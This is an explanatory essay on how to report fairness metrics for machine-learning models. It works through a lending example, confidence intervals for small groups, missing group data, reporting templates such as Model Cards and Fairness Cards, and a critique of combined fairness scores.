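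The author therefore has to protect small groups without hiding them. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, list several protections, such as combining groups, withholding very small counts and giving researchers access to the data in a secure environment. They want authors to say what they withheld and how this limits the confidence intervals and the choice of groups. Authors can also add a little random noise to each count, as long as they state how much.

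Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) warn in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* that combining groups into an "other" or mixed category can obscure the people in it, and that researchers sometimes drop people who do not fit a majority category. A model may perform worst for the smallest groups, so researchers should at least name the groups they merged or dropped and give their combined size.

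For true positive rates, a minimum number of people with the positive outcome makes more sense than a minimum number of applicants. Tomar left out groups with fewer than 25 people in the test data. At group B's base rate, 25 applicants would include only seven or eight who would repay, and the true positive rate would be calculated from them alone. Even if a group had 10 creditworthy members and the lender approved 8 of them, the 95% interval for its true positive rate would run from about 49% to 94%.

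According to Tomar, New York City's rules for hiring tools let auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data. In a study of 2,000 applicants that means fewer than 40 people, but in a study of a million it could mean almost 20,000, which is more than enough to measure. Authors who publish the number of people in each category have less need for such a rule, because readers can see how much data each rate is based on.

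### When some people's group is unknown

Many lenders and employers do not know the race or sex of everyone they assess. New York's auditors have to report how many people have unknown race or sex, and researchers could do the same by adding an "unknown" row to the table of counts. Readers can then work out how much the missing information could affect the results.

Suppose the lender had another 50 creditworthy applicants whose group it did not know, and that Model 1 approved 20 of them and rejected 30. If all 20 belonged to group A and all 30 to group B, the true positive rates would be 81% in group A (420 / 520) and 73% in group B (240 / 330). If all 20 belonged to group B and all 30 to group A, the rates would be 75% in group A and 81% in group B. The equal opportunity gap that the lender reported as zero could therefore be anything from 8 points in favour of group A to 6 points in favour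 of group B. These are extreme cases, but an author who wants to rule them out needs evidence about which groups the 50 applicants belong to.

Missing information can also affect which mitigation method is chosen. Tomar hid some people's race and sex from the mitigation methods and used a fixed rule to choose the best method. The choice differed from the one made with complete information in 37.3% of comparisons. But when Tomar kept all the information and repeated the audit with a different random seed, the choice changed in 53.8% of comparisons. The repeats also drew different samples of people, so the 53.8% reflects differences between samples as well as randomness in the algorithms. Even so, a reader who saw only the 37.3% would probably blame the missing information for changes that happen without it.

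Tomar proposes that audits report nine things, including the share of people whose group is unknown, whether this information is missing more often for some groups, and how much the result changes when repeated with complete information. Tomar's experiment best supports the last of these three. It provides little evidence about errors in the reported gaps, because Tomar measured the gaps with everyone's race and sex known.

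### A sample report for Model 1

A short report on the lender's first model could read as follows.

> At the lender's current cut-offs, Model 1 approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups. Our primary definition is equal opportunity, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. We registered the definition and the tolerance before opening the test data. We chose equal opportunity because the lender's customers told us their main concern was being refused a loan they could repay. We rejected demographic parity because we think it is acceptable for the lender to refuse people who would default, and predictive parity because it would mean refusing more creditworthy applicants in group B. We treat the repayment records as accurate because the lender applied the same deadlines to everyone.

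| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points, A minus B (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True positive rate (primary) | 80% | 80% | 0 (−5.7 to 5.7) |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 0 (−4.6 to 4.6) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 38% | 12 (7.7 to 16.3) |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 63% | 17 (10.9 to 22.8) |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 0 (−3.5 to 3.5) |

> The 90% interval for the primary gap runs from −4.8 to 4.8 points, which is within our tolerance. The model does not satisfy demographic parity or predictive parity. It approves a smaller share of group B than of group A, and 37% of those approved in group B default, compared with 20% in group A. Lowering the cut-off for group B (Model 2) equalizes selection rates but makes group B's true positive rate 10 points higher than group A's. With a higher cut-off for group B (Model 3), positive predictive values are equal, but group B's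 true positive rate is 13 points lower than group A's. The supplement gives the counts for all three cut-offs. We used no mitigation method, and we know every applicant's group. The supplier gave us the model's decisions but not its scores, so we could not check calibration.

Readers who think defaults matter more than refusals can reject the authors' conclusion and still use the report, because it gives the default rates and the counts behind them. The 90% interval only just falls within the 5-point tolerance. With half as many applicants, it would have extended almost 7 points on each side of the estimate, and the authors could not have claimed that the gap was within the tolerance.

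### What existing guidelines require

Researchers already have several templates for reporting on a model. The oldest discussed here, *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), proposes that developers release each model with one or two pages of documentation. In this model card, developers state which performance measures they chose and why they chose them over others. They report results for each group and for combinations of groups, along with cut-offs and confidence intervals. For classifiers, the paper recommends reporting the false positive rate, the false negative rate, the share of positive predictions that are wrong, and the share of negative predictions that are wrong, and stating which of these four error rates took priority.

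Those four rates are nearly as useful as the counts. For group B under Model 1 they are 20%, 20%, 37% and 10%, and readers can recover the base rate of 30% from the identity that links it to them. But readers can't get the group's size from the rates, so they can't calculate a confidence interval or merge groups. The paper's example, a card for a model that detects smiles, gives all four rates with intervals and explains what each one measures, but not which mattered most.

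The other templates differ mainly in how much they leave to the author:

- Authors of medical prediction studies who follow the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist from 2024, report every performance measure and the rationale for it, with confidence intervals and results for key subgroups. They also describe and explain anything they did to address fairness, and say whether the method of assessing outcomes was consistent across groups. The checklist names no fairness metric, so a paper could comply by giving AUROC for men and women separately.
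- Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, set out 30 practices agreed by 117 experts in medical AI. These include testing for bias with metrics such as true positive rates, statistical parity and equalized odds, and reporting any bias that remains. The practices on fairness do not include giving a reason for the metric.
- STANDING Together, the project that Alderman and colleagues describe, produced 29 recommendations on documenting and using health datasets. Its definition of "fairness methods" covers any statistical comparison between groups, which leaves the metric open.
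- NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist with each paper. In its 2025 form this covers limitations, reproducibility, statistical uncertainty and social impact, but has no question about the choice of fairness metric.
- Vladimirova and colleagues propose "Fairness Cards" for generative models, with eight mandatory fields. Developers state which harms they consider and from whose perspective, explain their choice of sensitive attributes, and register or justify the threshold for passing. They also report how often the model refuses requests from or about each group.

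| Template | Does it require a fairness metric? | Does it require the reason? | Does it require alternatives? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model Cards | Yes, as performance for each group | Yes | Recommends four error rates |
| TRIPOD+AI | Only performance for key subgroups | Yes, for performance measures and any fairness method | No |
| FUTURE-AI | Yes, with examples | Not in its fairness items | No |
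| STANDING Together | Leaves the metric open | Asks developers to document choices of data and model | No common set |
| NeurIPS checklist | No | No | No |
| Fairness Cards | Yes, several kinds | For attributes and thresholds; for metrics, only through the stated harms | Yes, several kinds of measure |
| Causal Cards | Only for causal claims | Yes, as causal assumptions | Yes, other causal models |

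Matos and colleagues say that the three medical guidelines treat fairness with "minimal specificity" and attribute this to poor understanding of the metrics. Model Cards come closest to covering the six items above. An author could cover all six by adding counts, a fixed primary definition and a comparison with the unmitigated model.

Fairness Cards are the best fit for language models, because the results depend on the prompts and counts alone are not enough. Vladimirova and colleagues gave one small model four kinds of writing task about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted how often its text contained words linked to stereotypes. An auditor who flagged any group with a rate above 5% would have flagged all four groups when the task was to continue a story, and none when the task was to write a personnel memo. Publishing the prompts would let readers see why two such audits disagree.

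### Whether templates change what authors do

A good template helps little if authors don't fill it in. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) examined documentation for 132 models, most of it presented as model cards. Only 35% of the documents discussed bias or ethics, and fewer than 10% gave any concrete measurement to support the discussion.

Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, labels every model's description a "Model Card" and gives users instructions for writing one. Bhat and colleagues sampled 50 of these descriptions and found that one discussed bias or ethics. On average, the 50 contained about as much information as GitHub descriptions that never mentioned model cards. Cards from companies and from GitHub users who had chosen the format contained more information, but these developers may already have been more careful. The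 raters recorded only whether information was present. They generally did not follow links to papers, so some models may have had better documentation elsewhere.

There is less evidence on the medical checklists. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data from breast cancer*, a 2026 review, checked nine studies against TRIPOD+AI. One fully reported how it had addressed fairness, and six did not report it at all. Nine studies on one narrow subject can't show whether the checklist improved reporting, especially without a comparison with studies from before the checklist existed.

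None of these works shows that a template makes authors more likely to justify a fairness metric. Bhat and colleagues suggest prompting developers while they build the model instead of afterwards, and built a tool that does this. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, the tool led people to consider ethical questions more deliberately. A journal or conference could run a larger test by requiring the six items in some tracks and comparing those papers with papers from its other tracks.

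### Why one combined score is a poor substitute

Averaging the gaps into one fairness score would be simpler, but it would hide from readers that the result depends on which definitions are included. For the lender, averaging the gaps for demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity gives 0.07 for Model 1, 0.12 for Model 2 and 0.13 for Model 3, so Model 1 has the lowest score. This average counts true positive rates twice, under equal opportunity and again under equalized odds. If another author averaged the gaps for demographic parity, predictive parity and its counterpart for rejections, the scores would be 0.13, 0.13 and 0.11, and Model 3 would have the lowest score.

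*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* proposes a different kind of summary, the Fairness Disagreement Index, which measures how much several metrics conflict. For each pair of metrics, the index rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 and takes the average difference between the groups' values. It also takes the average difference between the groups' ranks. It weights these two averages equally and then averages over all pairs, so zero means perfect agreement.

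The study tested the index on unlabelled face photographs, which it grouped by the first letter of people's names (A to F, G to L, M to R and S to Z). One table lists the four groups' results at a single cut-off.

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

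All three measures put the groups in the same order, with A served best and D worst, so the index should be close to zero. But high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, and the formula does not adjust for this. If it ranks every measure from highest to lowest, accuracy puts the groups in the opposite order to the error rates, and the index comes to 0.91. Replacing accuracy with the overall error rate (1 − accuracy) makes a high value bad for all three measures and lowers the index to 0.02.

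The study reports values of 1.10 to 1.14 at other cut-offs as evidence of substantial disagreement. With these three measures and four groups, reversed rankings alone could not raise the index above 1, so some of that disagreement may be real. Readers can't tell how much of it is real without the groups' results at those cut-offs. The index also grows with the number of groups, because ranks can differ by more, so values from a study with four groups are not comparable with values from a study with eight.

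The table's accuracy figures are also inconsistent with its error rates. A model's overall accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracies on the two kinds of case, so it must lie between them. With error rates of 5% and 3%, group A's accuracy has to be between 95% and 97%, but the table gives 90%. The other three rows are impossible for the same reason. A reviewer with the counts could have found which figures were wrong.

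### Whether more numbers help

Readers may find six kinds of result hard to follow, and an author could emphasize the flattering ones. The first is mostly a layout problem. The abstract and main text need the primary result, the short table of rates and a sentence on any definition the model fails. The counts can go in a supplement or data file, where people who want to compare studies will look for them.

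When a paper reports several metrics, the author has more to choose from when writing the abstract, but readers can check that choice against the other results. They can't do this if the author calculates several metrics and publishes only one. If the lender's analysts praised Model 2 for its equal selection rates, anyone with the counts could point out that 46% of the people it approves in group B default. Naming the primary definition in advance also limits selective emphasis, because the paper's main claim then depends on one gap and the other gaps are descriptive.

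Vladimirova and colleagues consider a related worry, that a standard form will turn into box-ticking and make poor work look objective. They reply that the form standardizes what authors disclose and leaves them free to disagree about what is fair. They admit that developers could still pick convenient prompts.

Nobody seems to have tested how well readers understand reports of this kind, and Tomar says the intended readers have not yet tried the proposed audit standard. Researchers could test this by giving some reviewers a paper with a single fairness metric and others the same paper with the full report, then asking both groups which definitions the model fails and which applicants it harms.
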